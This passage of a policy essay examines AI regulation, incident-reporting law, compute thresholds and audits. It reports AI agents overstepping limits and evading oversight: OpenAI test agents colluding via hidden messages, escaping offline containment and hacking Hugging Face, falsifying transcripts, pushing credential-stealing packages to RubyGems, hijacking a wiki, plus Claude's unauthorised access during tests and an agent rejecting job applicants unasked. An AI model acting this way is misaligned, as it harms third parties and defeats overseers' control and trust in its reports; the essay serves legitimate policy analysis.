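China wrote new rules almost as quickly. Its internet regulator published draft measures on generative AI in April 2023 and final ones in July, and they took effect on 15 August, eight and a half months after ChatGPT's release. The measures make providers responsible for the content their services generate and require some providers to pass a security assessment. The regulator did not need a legislative vote, and it could build on the registration system it already ran for recommendation algorithms. The draft would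 have required providers to guarantee that training data was truthful, but after consultation the regulator asked them only to take effective steps to improve it.

China's speed is evidence that regulators can sometimes keep up, but it was possible partly because the agency involved had few outside checks. The same measures require generated content to reflect "core socialist values", and critics of that rule had little chance to stop it.

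The EU's ban on AI systems that make non-consensual sexual images of real people may be a more useful example for other democracies. The Commission proposed the package that postponed the high-risk rules on 19 November 2025. Soon afterwards, people used the chatbot Grok to make sexual images of real women and children without their consent. Lawmakers added the ban to the package, which Parliament passed on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*). The ban applies from December 2026, about a year after the scandal.

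Applying the formula to these cases shows how widely the delays differ:

| Interval | Months | Growth if *d* = 7 | Growth if *d* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's release to Italy's order | 4 | 1.5 | 2 |
| EU postponement, from proposal to entry into force | 8 | 2.2 | 4 |
| ChatGPT's release to China's measures taking effect | 8.5 | 2.3 | 4.4 |
| Request for EU standards to legal recognition of the first | 41 | 58 | about 1,200 |
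| ChatGPT's release to enforceable EU duties on general-purpose models | 44 | 78 | about 2,000 |

### Whether the delay was a choice

Part of the EU's delay was clearly avoidable. Governments that missed the deadline for naming an authority did not face a hard technical problem, and the size of the AI Office is a budget decision. The EU institutions spent more than three years on the original Act, but amended it in eight months when the high-risk deadline was close.

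The fast rules all left the details open, though. The ban on sexual images covers systems designed to make them, and also systems that foreseeably make them and lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Lawmakers could agree on those words without settling how well a filter must work. China's phrase "effective steps" is similarly open. A standard for risk management or cybersecurity has to supply that detail, and no government has yet produced a detailed, tested standard for general-purpose AI within a few months. Some of the delay in writing standards may therefore be inherent, because experts first have to find out what works.

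More staff and firmer deadlines would do little to shorten that part of the delay, so that part is a better argument for broad duties whose details officials can revise later.

The six drafts that CEN and CENELEC gave to a small group offer a partial test of why the standards are late. If the group finishes them within about a year and the Commission accepts them without major changes, then much of the earlier delay came from how the committee worked, which the EU could have changed sooner. If the drafts are late again, or the Commission sends them back, the subject itself is probably hard to write standards for. A more telling result may come in 2027. If lawmakers postpone the high-risk rules a second time even though the standards are ready and the authorities are in place, the delay will be hard to explain by anything except politics.

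## Do the legal categories fit general-purpose models and agents?

Lawmakers can meet every deadline and still write rules around the wrong categories. The European Commission drafted the AI Act in 2021 as a law about products, classified by their providers' intended uses. Lawmakers added general-purpose models later, but neither these models nor the agents built on them fit easily into the Act's categories.

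### Sorting by purpose

The Act has roughly four tiers. It bans a few practices, such as some kinds of social scoring, and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems. It sets lighter transparency requirements for chatbots and some other systems, and almost no requirements for most of the rest, such as spam filters.

A system can be high-risk for two reasons. It may be a product that EU product-safety law already covers, such as a lift, or a safety component of such a product. Or its intended purpose may fall within one of eight listed areas, which include education, employment and the administration of justice. The provider sets the intended purpose through its instructions, contracts and advertising.

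This works well for a program that scores loan applications, and *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains why. Systems built for one task mostly help somebody make a decision, so they raise similar worries about fairness and explanation whether the decision is about a loan, a job or a flat. Evaluators can also test them on past cases with known outcomes.

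The same general-purpose model can write a children's story, draft a contract and rank job applicants. The risks of those uses have little in common beyond the model's technical properties, such as its size, so rules aimed at the model tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". Legislators also apply rules suited to narrower systems to general-purpose models. A New Mexico bill defined AI broadly enough to include these models, but called for disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind an output. That requirement makes sense for a credit score, but very little sense for a model trained on a large part of the internet.

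The Commission's draft guidelines from May 2026, which Gardhouse and colleagues describe, would make it much harder for a provider to avoid the high-risk tier by naming no particular purpose for a general assistant. The Commission would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless the provider excludes high-risk uses in all of its materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if other materials suggested that such uses were feasible and foreseeable. This is sensible but blunt, because a provider must either accept duties meant for hiring software across its whole assistant or forbid a use that some customers will try anyway.

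Lawmakers added a separate chapter on the models themselves after ChatGPT came out. It relies on a distinction between a model and a system. A model is essentially the set of numbers, called weights, that training produces, and a system puts a model to use with an interface, instructions and perhaps tools. Claude is a model, and the agent that ran Anthropic's vending machine was a system built on it. Providers of general-purpose models must document them, and providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

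### An agent from several firms

Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act covers agents but fits them badly. The Act assumes that an AI system has clear boundaries when it goes on sale, that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that each firm involved has a distinct role.

Suppose a logistics company buys an AI agent for office work. One firm trained the underlying model, a second built the agent, and a third supplies the software that connects it to the company's personnel records. The second firm sells the agent for email and scheduling, and rules out its use in hiring in all its materials. A manager tells the agent to get the warehouse back to full strength by Christmas. The agent finds job applications in the inbox, ranks them and sends rejections.

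Screening applicants is a high-risk use, so somebody should now have the duties of a high-risk provider. Under a provision amended in 2026, a company that changes a system's intended purpose in this way becomes its provider. The original provider must then supply technical documentation, a list of known weaknesses and access for testing, unless it clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use, as the second firm did here. The logistics company could therefore have a developer's duties for software whose workings it cannot inspect, with no right to the developer's help.

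It is unclear whether the company changed the purpose, because the manager never mentioned screening applicants and the agent chose that step itself. The Act's roles depend on a person deciding what a system is for, but an agent with a broad goal partly decides this as it works. The firm that supplied the link to the personnel records made the rejections possible, but it provides neither a model nor an AI system, so the Act mostly leaves its responsibilities to private contracts.

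The duties would also be awkward to apply. The provider of a high-risk system has to declare how accurate it is, which assumes there are right answers. An evaluator can check an image classifier against labelled pictures, but has no list of correct ways to staff a warehouse to check an agent against. And if a company later connects the agent to its payroll system, the risks will change even though the model has not.

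The Act does require continuous risk management for high-risk systems. The EU code of practice goes further and requires providers that sign it to test their most capable models with tools attached and to consider the risk of collusion with other AI systems. The warehouse is also a harder case than most. An agent that one firm builds only to handle refunds, for example, is fairly easy to place in one of the tiers.

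### What happened at Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 raises a different problem, because nobody had put the agents to commercial use. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing how well several models could hack, with weaker safeguards than it applies to its products. It intended the agents to work separately and offline. They found ways to leave messages for one another and reached the internet. While looking for solutions to the test, they broke into Hugging Face's systems and obtained a limited amount of private data.

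Two models matter for the legal analysis. A research model that OpenAI did not intend to release carried out most of the attack. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released publicly on 9 July, played a smaller part and copied some private test data into a public dataset. The main break-in happened over the next few days. OpenAI discovered the activity on 19 July, linked it to Hugging Face the next day and announced its involvement on 21 July. One of its teams had noticed some early signs in late May.

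The code of practice already listed collusion between AI systems as a risk, so its drafters had foreseen this kind of behaviour. It was much less clear whether OpenAI had to report it to a regulator.

### Whether OpenAI had to report it

When a model with systemic risk is involved in a "serious incident", the AI Act obliges its provider to tell the AI Office promptly. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* examines whether the attack was one. The Act's definition covers an incident that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

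- a death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The attack injured nobody, Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and no public evidence suggests a serious enough breach of fundamental rights. The remaining criterion is harm to property, which here appears to mean physical objects. On this reading, hundreds of agents could break into a company and copy its data without causing a serious incident, while one agent that wrecked an expensive machine might well cause one. This gap arose because lawmakers wrote the Act's definition of a serious incident for systems, then used it in the chapter on models without adapting it.

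The Commission has tried to fill this gap. In its guidelines on general-purpose models, it counts serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model" as serious incidents, and gives cyberattacks and "(self-)exfiltration" as examples. In self-exfiltration, a model copies its own weights out of a secure environment. The code of practice, which OpenAI signed, has similar wording.

The Institute for Law & AI argues that the wording of these passages can cover attacks *by* a model, not only attacks *on* one, because a model that exfiltrates itself is the one acting. This seems right, especially since the code lists hacking by a model among the risks that signatories must assess. But neither document binds a court.

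Another difficulty is that the Act applies to models that a provider has placed on the EU market, and OpenAI had no plans to sell the research model. The incident could still fall under the Act through GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available by the time of the break-in, because an indirect contribution is enough. A useful report would then also have to describe the research model, which did most of the damage.

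If OpenAI had tested only the research model, without Sol, the danger to Hugging Face could have been just as great, but the duty to report would have been much more doubtful. The Commission dates a provider's duties from the main training run. But Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation" built around concepts such as placing on the market, which makes it hard to tell how it applies to unreleased models.

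OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group, the code requires signatories to submit a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, then updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. OpenAI's report is modest evidence that the system works. But Hugging Face had already announced the break-in, so we can learn little from it about whether companies would report incidents they could keep quiet.

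### Two less obvious incidents

In May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded the software repository RubyGems with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report the incident to the AI Office. The Institute for Law & AI suspects that legal uncertainty was at least part of the reason. OpenAI may also have been reluctant to report the incident or failed to recognise the problem, and the public facts are not enough to tell which of these explanations apply.

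In the other incident, OpenAI's agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki over two months, partly to pass messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the incident does not fit neatly into the categories of security breach or serious harm. OpenAI had classed it as misalignment, which means the models behaved in ways their developers did not intend. OpenAI handled the Hugging Face attack under its procedure for security incidents.

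OpenAI later filed an EU report on the wiki. The Commission would not say when it received the report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, and it was unclear which duty the report was meant to satisfy. The hijacking did little obvious damage but was arguably as informative as the break-in, since it showed agents coordinating without permission. A definition based on harm tends to exclude such warnings.

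### The same facts in California

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent threat, they have 24 hours to alert the authorities, according to a committee analysis from the California Assembly. The Institute for Law & AI sets out the statute's four categories, which are easy to compare with what happened at Hugging Face:

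| Event | Further condition | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of a frontier model's weights | It causes death or bodily injury | No known theft or injury |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | It causes death or bodily injury | Loss of control, but no injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Far below this |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls | This "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" | Arguable |

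Only the last category plausibly fits. Some of the agents falsified their transcripts, and OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". But the developer has to judge whether the risk of catastrophe has materially increased, and could decide in good faith that it has not. The reporting duty also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and public information does not show whether the research model was one. California therefore probably had no right to a report on the attack by OpenAI's models, even though the company is based in San Francisco.

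The legal gap is even clearer in the wiki case. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far "wouldn't actually cover these events".

Some of these limits were deliberate. The bill's supporters narrowed it to address opponents' concerns, according to a copy of the California Assembly's analysis (2025). They excluded models below the compute threshold and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust a definition by regulation. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required a state agency to update the bill's definition of a covered model every year (LegiPlex), but Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that models behind the frontier may one day pose a catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that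 time".

### Executive Order N-9-26 and the proposed repairs

Newsom began that repair with Executive Order N-9-26 in September 2026, about two months after the attack. The order directed the Government Operations Agency to recommend changes to the law, including a definition of critical safety incidents that would cover a loss of control like the one at Hugging Face. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, including a "kill switch".

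The Institute for Law & AI recommends several amendments to SB 53:

- Developers would report certain events whether or not they caused harm. These include a model getting round its developer's controls, an autonomous cyberattack, and unauthorised access to unreleased weights.
- The Office of Emergency Services could add further categories by regulation.
- The duty would cover all of a frontier developer's foundation models, including internal ones and those still in training.
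- Developers would also report near misses, and anything else they considered important to public safety, public health or national security.
- The state could compel records and testimony, and developers would have to keep evidence for five years.
- Large developers would send the state quarterly risk reports, which it could share with other governments. It could also warn other companies about a shared weakness.

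The first change is probably the most valuable, because an engineer can observe that a model has attacked another company's computers, while whether it "materially increased catastrophic risk" is a matter of judgement. The new definition would clearly cover the Hugging Face incident. It would probably also cover the RubyGems incident, and the wiki incident if the agents had got round a control to reach the wiki.

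It could also produce too many reports to review individually. The Institute for Law & AI cites an Axios report that AI companies and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of questionable behaviour. If even a small share of these involved a model getting round a control, the Office of Emergency Services would need a way to separate important reports from trivial ones. Letting developers report minor cases in batches might help.

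Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation and nuclear power, and found that few systems try both to learn from incidents and to hold companies responsible, because a company that fears a fine has a reason not to volunteer information. The Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of staff. California might similarly keep confidential reports of near misses separate from its investigations of serious attacks. For Europe, the Institute for Law & AI suggests shielding companies from sanctions if they report incidents, or at least treating them as acting in good faith.

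The state's November report also recommended wider incident reporting, according to the Governor of California. On 1 December, Newsom said that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report, and that he would issue another order the following week so that agencies could prepare. Wolffe (2026), in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, adds that laws passed in a special session could take effect immediately, though Becerra would probably be the one to call it. Becerra has promised "full incident reporting". Lawmakers drafted the bills less than five months after the attack, which is quick for a legislature, but the old definition stays in force until one of the bills becomes law.

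### How compute thresholds age

Both the AI Act and SB 53 use training computation as a rough measure of what a model can do. For many language models, a common rule of thumb is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 500 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) on 20 trillion tokens (words and parts of words) would take about 6 × 10^25 operations. That is six times the AI Act's threshold of 10^25, but only 60% of SB 53's threshold of 10^26.

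How fast a threshold goes out of date depends on how quickly developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation. If the computation needed falls by a factor of *g* each year, an ability that once took 10^26 operations will take 10^25 after log(10)/log(*g*) years. That is about two years if *g* is 3, and about fifteen months if *g* is 6. These values of *g* are illustrative, and progress is unlikely to be so smooth.

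Wang and colleagues report that some systems already match the most capable ones with far less computation. The Institute for Law & AI expects that models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations will soon surpass today's best. SB 53's reporting duty would not cover an incident involving one of those models, however much harm it did. Outsiders also cannot always check whether a model exceeds the threshold, as with OpenAI's research model, so a regulator would need the company's figures.

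The EU threshold of 10^25 operations is ten times lower, so capable models should take longer to fall below it. It is also less rigid, because passing it only creates a presumption of systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model trained with less computation if its capabilities are comparable to those of the most advanced models. But a low threshold will cover more and more ordinary models as large training runs become common.

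Thresholds also encourage avoidance. Wang and colleagues compare them to EU rules on genetically modified crops, which targeted one technique for altering DNA, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may be at least as risky. Wang and colleagues would generally regulate the uses and effects of AI, and rely on technical measures such as computation only when other rules are impractical, the benefits outweigh the harms, and the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology itself.

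The Hugging Face attack shows why rules about use are not enough, since the agents did the damage during testing, before anybody had a use to regulate. At that stage, some rule has to apply to the developer or the model. Gardhouse and colleagues credit SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act with moving towards regulating the developer, although they worry that such laws don't cover capable agents from smaller companies. SB 53's reporting duty still depends partly on the model, because frontier developers have to report only incidents involving their frontier models. The Institute for Law & AI's amendment would remove that limit. Even then, a company that kept every model below 10^26 operations would not count as a frontier developer and would have no duty to report.

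### Whether interpretation can repair the gaps

Defenders of the EU's approach can reply that courts don't have to read the AI Act so literally. The EU Court of Justice considers a provision's purpose and context as well as its wording, which lawyers call purposive interpretation. Incident reporting is meant to tell the AI Office when a systemic risk is materialising, and it would be strange if the office were entitled to hear about a damaged machine but not about hundreds of agents attacking a company. The code of practice calls purposive interpretation "particularly important" because AI develops so quickly. The Commission can also amend its guidelines without going back to Parliament. The Institute for Law & AI wants the Commission to confirm that attacks by a model count as reportable incidents, and to clarify when near misses do.

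This is a good defence of the reporting duty. Key words such as "serious" and "indirectly" are open to interpretation, and reading them broadly places fairly little burden on companies because, under the code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The defence is less convincing as a basis for fines, because a company could argue that neither the Act nor any binding document had required it to report.

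California's law leaves courts much less room for this kind of repair. No court could plausibly read "death or bodily injury" to include stolen data, or treat 9 × 10^25 operations as exceeding a threshold of 10^26. Interpretation would also help little in the logistics company's case, because the firm that linked the agent to the personnel records would still be neither a model provider nor a system provider.

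A court ruling could settle the European question, most likely after the AI Office fined a provider for failing to report and the provider appealed. RubyGems may be a poor test because it happened before the Commission could impose fines. An attack involving only unreleased models would be a better test. If the provider promptly reported it as a legal duty, the guidelines and the code would be working. If the provider stayed silent and a court agreed that the models were outside the Act, lawmakers would have to amend it. In California, much will depend on whether the new bills require developers to report an attack when it happens or only after somebody has been hurt.

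## Do checklists, audits and ethical review find the problems that matter?

Checklists, audits and ethical review are supposed to catch problems before developers have to file an incident report, while somebody can still change the design or cancel the project. Whether they succeed depends on what the reviewer looks at, when the review happens, and whether anyone has to act on the result.

| Instrument | What the reviewer examines | When | Who can stop the project |
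|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | The team's own answers to set questions | During design, or just before launch | Whoever manages the team |
| Bias audit in New York City | A hiring tool's results, by sex and race | At most a year before use | Nobody, merely because the result is bad |
| Ethical review | A written plan | Before the work starts or the money arrives | The committee or funder, if its decision is binding |
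| Company risk report | The company's own models and safeguards | Every few months | The company |

Most of these reviews describe a system as it is on one day. Suppose the logistics company with the warehouse had filled in a checklist before buying its office agent, and one question was whether the system would affect who got a job. The company could have truthfully answered no, even though the agent later rejected applicants. A question about what the agent could access, such as the inbox where applications arrived, would have been a better guide to what it later did than a question about its purpose.

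Gardhouse and colleagues argue that intermittent oversight does not equip regulators to track what agents do and intervene. Repeating the review helps somewhat, but if a provider updates its model every month, an annual audit will be out of date for most of the year.

### Whether checklists change decisions

For the best-known study of AI checklists, *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020), Michael Madaio and colleagues worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies to draw up a fairness checklist. Fairness work in these companies was often ad hoc and depended on individual advocates. A checklist could give those advocates official backing when they raised awkward questions, but it could also turn into box-ticking if the company's culture rewarded speed. The researchers did not test whether using the checklist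 changed any product.

Karen Boyd came closer to such a test in 2021. She gave 23 machine-learning engineers a deliberately problematic dataset and asked them to think aloud while they worked with it. Eleven of them also had a datasheet, a standard form that describes how a dataset was created and what it is suitable for. Those engineers raised ethical issues earlier and more often than the others. The study was small, and engineers who notice a problem may not act on it.

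At the 2024 NeurIPS machine learning conference, Alexander Goldberg and colleagues let authors use a language model to check their answers to the conference's paper checklist. Authors submitted 234 papers, and about 70% of those who answered a survey said they would revise their paper or their checklist answers. The researchers could also raise the scores the model gave by making up justifications.

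Studies of whether surgical checklists reduce deaths have had mixed results. In a 2009 study of eight hospitals, deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% once staff began using a World Health Organization checklist. A 2014 study of 101 Ontario hospitals found no significant fall in deaths after they adopted surgical checklists, although the hospitals reported very high use. The hospitals in the first study had introduced the checklist with training and close attention, so staff in the two studies may have used similar checklists quite differently. Surgery is also an easier case than AI, because staff know before every operation that somebody must count the sponges, while nobody can list in advance the steps an AI agent will take.

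*The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali, 2026) reviews 130 studies and concludes that oversight through retrospective checklists fails. That may be right, but the review is weak evidence for it. The researchers are promoting their own audit card as the replacement, and they describe the Hugging Face incident as exposed tokens and leaked secrets, when OpenAI's agents had broken in. Their most useful proposal is that failing a critical safety test should block a release regardless of its other scores. On an ordinary checklist, a manager can treat one bad answer among thirty good ones as a pass.

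### New York City's hiring audits

An audit should be harder to ignore because an outsider conducts it. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

The main measure is the impact ratio:

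impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool advances 60 of 200 men and 42 of 200 women, the rates are 30% and 21%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.7. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. But the city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.7 and keep using the tool, subject to ordinary discrimination law. The ratio also doesn't measure how well the tool identifies good candidates, and even a program that chose at random would score close to 1.

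The required tests cover sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability, and an auditor may exclude a group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list demographic coverage, the impact ratio and unreliable data among the law's problems. They work for an audit firm that sells software for complying with this law, so they have a commercial interest in audits but also see many of them.

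The city's rules leave the auditor or a standards body to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). The rules also allow an audit to leave out some historical data, such as data from a particular period, if the published summary discloses this. Two honest auditors could therefore publish different ratios for the same tool.

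For *Null Compliance* (Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers a tool only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An employer with no audit on its website might use no such tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or might be ignoring the law, and an outsider cannot tell which.

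In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city had enforced the law. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had relied mostly on complaints, and in two years it had received two. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the right department. The department had also examined 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

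This is a clear failure of enforcement, and the city could correct much of it with trained staff and a working telephone line. Waiting for complaints was never likely to work, because candidates rarely know that a program rejected them. Employers have little reason to volunteer, since fines start at no more than $500 and publishing a low ratio could help a rejected applicant sue.

But even perfect enforcement would mostly produce more published ratios. It would not take a biased tool out of use or affect the logistics company, which never chose a hiring tool. Those are faults in how the city wrote the law. An auditor with proper access could already test for age bias if asked.

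### Ethical review at Stanford and Zurich

Federal rules direct American research ethics boards not to consider the possible long-range effects of applying what a study discovers, so the boards protect participants and mostly ignore everyone else. Stanford University set up its Ethics and Society Review to cover the effects they leave out.

*Ethics and Society Review* (2021), by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, reports on the first year of a review that researchers must complete before they receive money from a participating programme. Researchers describe the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them. A panel from several disciplines then responds and may ask for changes. In the first year, the panel considered 41 proposals to an AI grant programme. It most often raised harm to minority groups, the involvement of affected people, misuse, and who was represented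 in the data.

Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. Only about 26 people answered, so the first figure could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 77%. Respondents may also have answered favorably because the panel can affect their next grant. Even so, this is some of the better evidence that review can change a project's design. Timing probably explains a good part of the effect, because the panel sees a project while its plan is still easy to change. The panel also has influence because it controls funding the researcher wants.

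An experiment by researchers at the University of Zurich went much worse. From late 2024 into 2025, they used AI to post more than 1,700 comments on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion, to test how persuasive the comments were. In some comments, the AI posed as a rape survivor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments, and its members did not know they were in a study. The researchers told the moderators only afterwards, and the moderators made the experiment public in April 2025.

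A faculty ethics committee had looked at the plan a year earlier. It told the researchers the study would be exceptionally challenging and advised them to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. The researchers went ahead without doing the last two. The university later explained that the committee's opinions were not legally binding.

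So the committee had found much of what people later objected to, but it had no power to insist on changes. Even a binding decision might not have prevented a second failure, because a single approval in advance cannot catch changes made later. According to the moderators, the committee had reviewed arguments based on people's values. During the experiment the researchers switched to personalised arguments without consulting the committee first, using a language model to guess each person's age, gender, ethnicity and politics from earlier posts.

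The members of the forum had already taken part by the time the university responded to the complaint. It issued a formal warning to the lead researcher, the researchers decided not to publish, and the committee said it would review such studies more strictly.

### Promises that companies make and measure themselves

AI companies have made many safety promises that no committee enforces. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen of them agreed to eight voluntary commitments drawn up by the White House, including outside testing and protecting their models' weights from theft. Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting weights was only 17%, with eleven companies scoring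 zero.

These scores have the same weakness as the count of New York audits. A company that publishes nothing about its security gets zero, whether that security is excellent or nonexistent. The study is therefore better evidence that outsiders can't check the promises than that the companies broke them.

A company's safety framework is more specific than these promises, but the company can rewrite it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a dispute between Amodei and Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. Calvin complained that the third version of Anthropic's framework dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risk was under control. He also objected that a second document, Anthropic's frontier compliance framework, contains nothing binding about how the company uses models internally.

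Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. He has a point, since a promise written for the models of 2023 may not suit those of 2026. But a commitment to stop matters most when stopping has become expensive, which is also when the company will most want flexibility.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic also publishes regular reports on the risk from its models. The 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), released in August, uses eight claims, supported by narrower ones, to make its case on misalignment. One claim is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Another is that a model is "very unlikely" to be pervasively and severely misaligned without anyone knowing. Others are that safeguards would probably limit the harm if these judgements were wrong. Anthropic lists several limitations, including that its models may recognise tests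 more often than it believes. It also had Claude, a careful but hardly independent reader, review the assessment.

Anthropic concluded in its Risk Report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. METR, which measures the length of tasks AI can do, reviewed that part of the report in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tended to agree with the conclusion, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

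If the risk is low because the models cannot do enough damage, it will rise as they improve, and the company may not be able to tell when that happens.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or removed any part of it, but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

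METR got much more access for its next assessment, which examined how much AI was speeding up AI research. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's, and that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had updated that threshold since its previous report. The change may well be an improvement, but it was made by the company whose models are measured against the threshold.

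More access did not let the public see more. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. That is a respectable reason, especially to anyone who wants AI to slow down. But readers must now trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement, though they still cannot check it.

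Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "auditing" such claims is premature. No settled method exists for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the alignment tests that companies report. A financial auditor can check accounts against accepted rules, while METR has to judge how much a new kind of evidence is worth. The difficulty lies mostly in the methods of measurement, so a legal duty to hire an auditor would not remove it.

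Reviewing AI systems over a period of time, instead of at launch, would help. METR tried this in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The pilot assessed the risk from agents the four companies were using internally over one month, whether or not a product was about to launch. Reviewers can repeat such an assessment as the agents change.

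### The case for keeping them

Outside review has already changed a company's report. METR (2026) examined the automated-research section of Anthropic's previous report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR later updated its review to account for revisions Anthropic was expected to make.

Preparing records for outside reviewers can also expose problems that an internal search missed. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search had overlooked some transcripts, which the company found in August while assembling records for METR. They contained a fourth case. Anthropic then ran an initial scan of roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review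 the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

The fourth case dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered that model, had agreed that the risk of sabotage was very low, partly because weeks of public use had passed without a major incident. The January case happened in a test, so it does not contradict METR. But it shows how easily an incident can go unnoticed, and how much even a good review depends on records that someone else keeps.

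Self-assessment produces some of those records. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, points out that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that guard against help with chemical and biological weapons, and had not noticed it earlier. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists other admissions, including a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. He values the reports because they disclose things the company could have kept quiet. He notes that Anthropic's trust, a body meant to keep the company to its mission, could have requested an outside review but had not.

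Courts and regulators can use checklists and similar documents. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a voluntary promise becomes enforceable once it is in that framework. In a negligence case, the passer-by with the broken hip would have a much stronger claim if the landlord's checklist said "not checked" beside the question of what else the agent could reach. Landlords who know this may avoid keeping a checklist.

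These instruments are also quick to revise. The Zurich committee could tighten its procedures within weeks, whereas the first European technical standard for the AI Act took 41 months. That speed is an advantage with agents, as long as someone other than the developer can object when a revision weakens the rules.

### A weak instrument or weak enforcement

A fault gets fixed only if somebody carries out the review, the reviewer finds the fault, and someone with power acts on it. Suppose the chances of these three steps are 20%, 60% and 50%. Then 6% of faults get fixed. Reviewers who found 90% of faults would raise that only to 9%, while carrying out every review would raise it to 30%. With other numbers the priority could be different, and for AI nobody has good estimates of any of the three.

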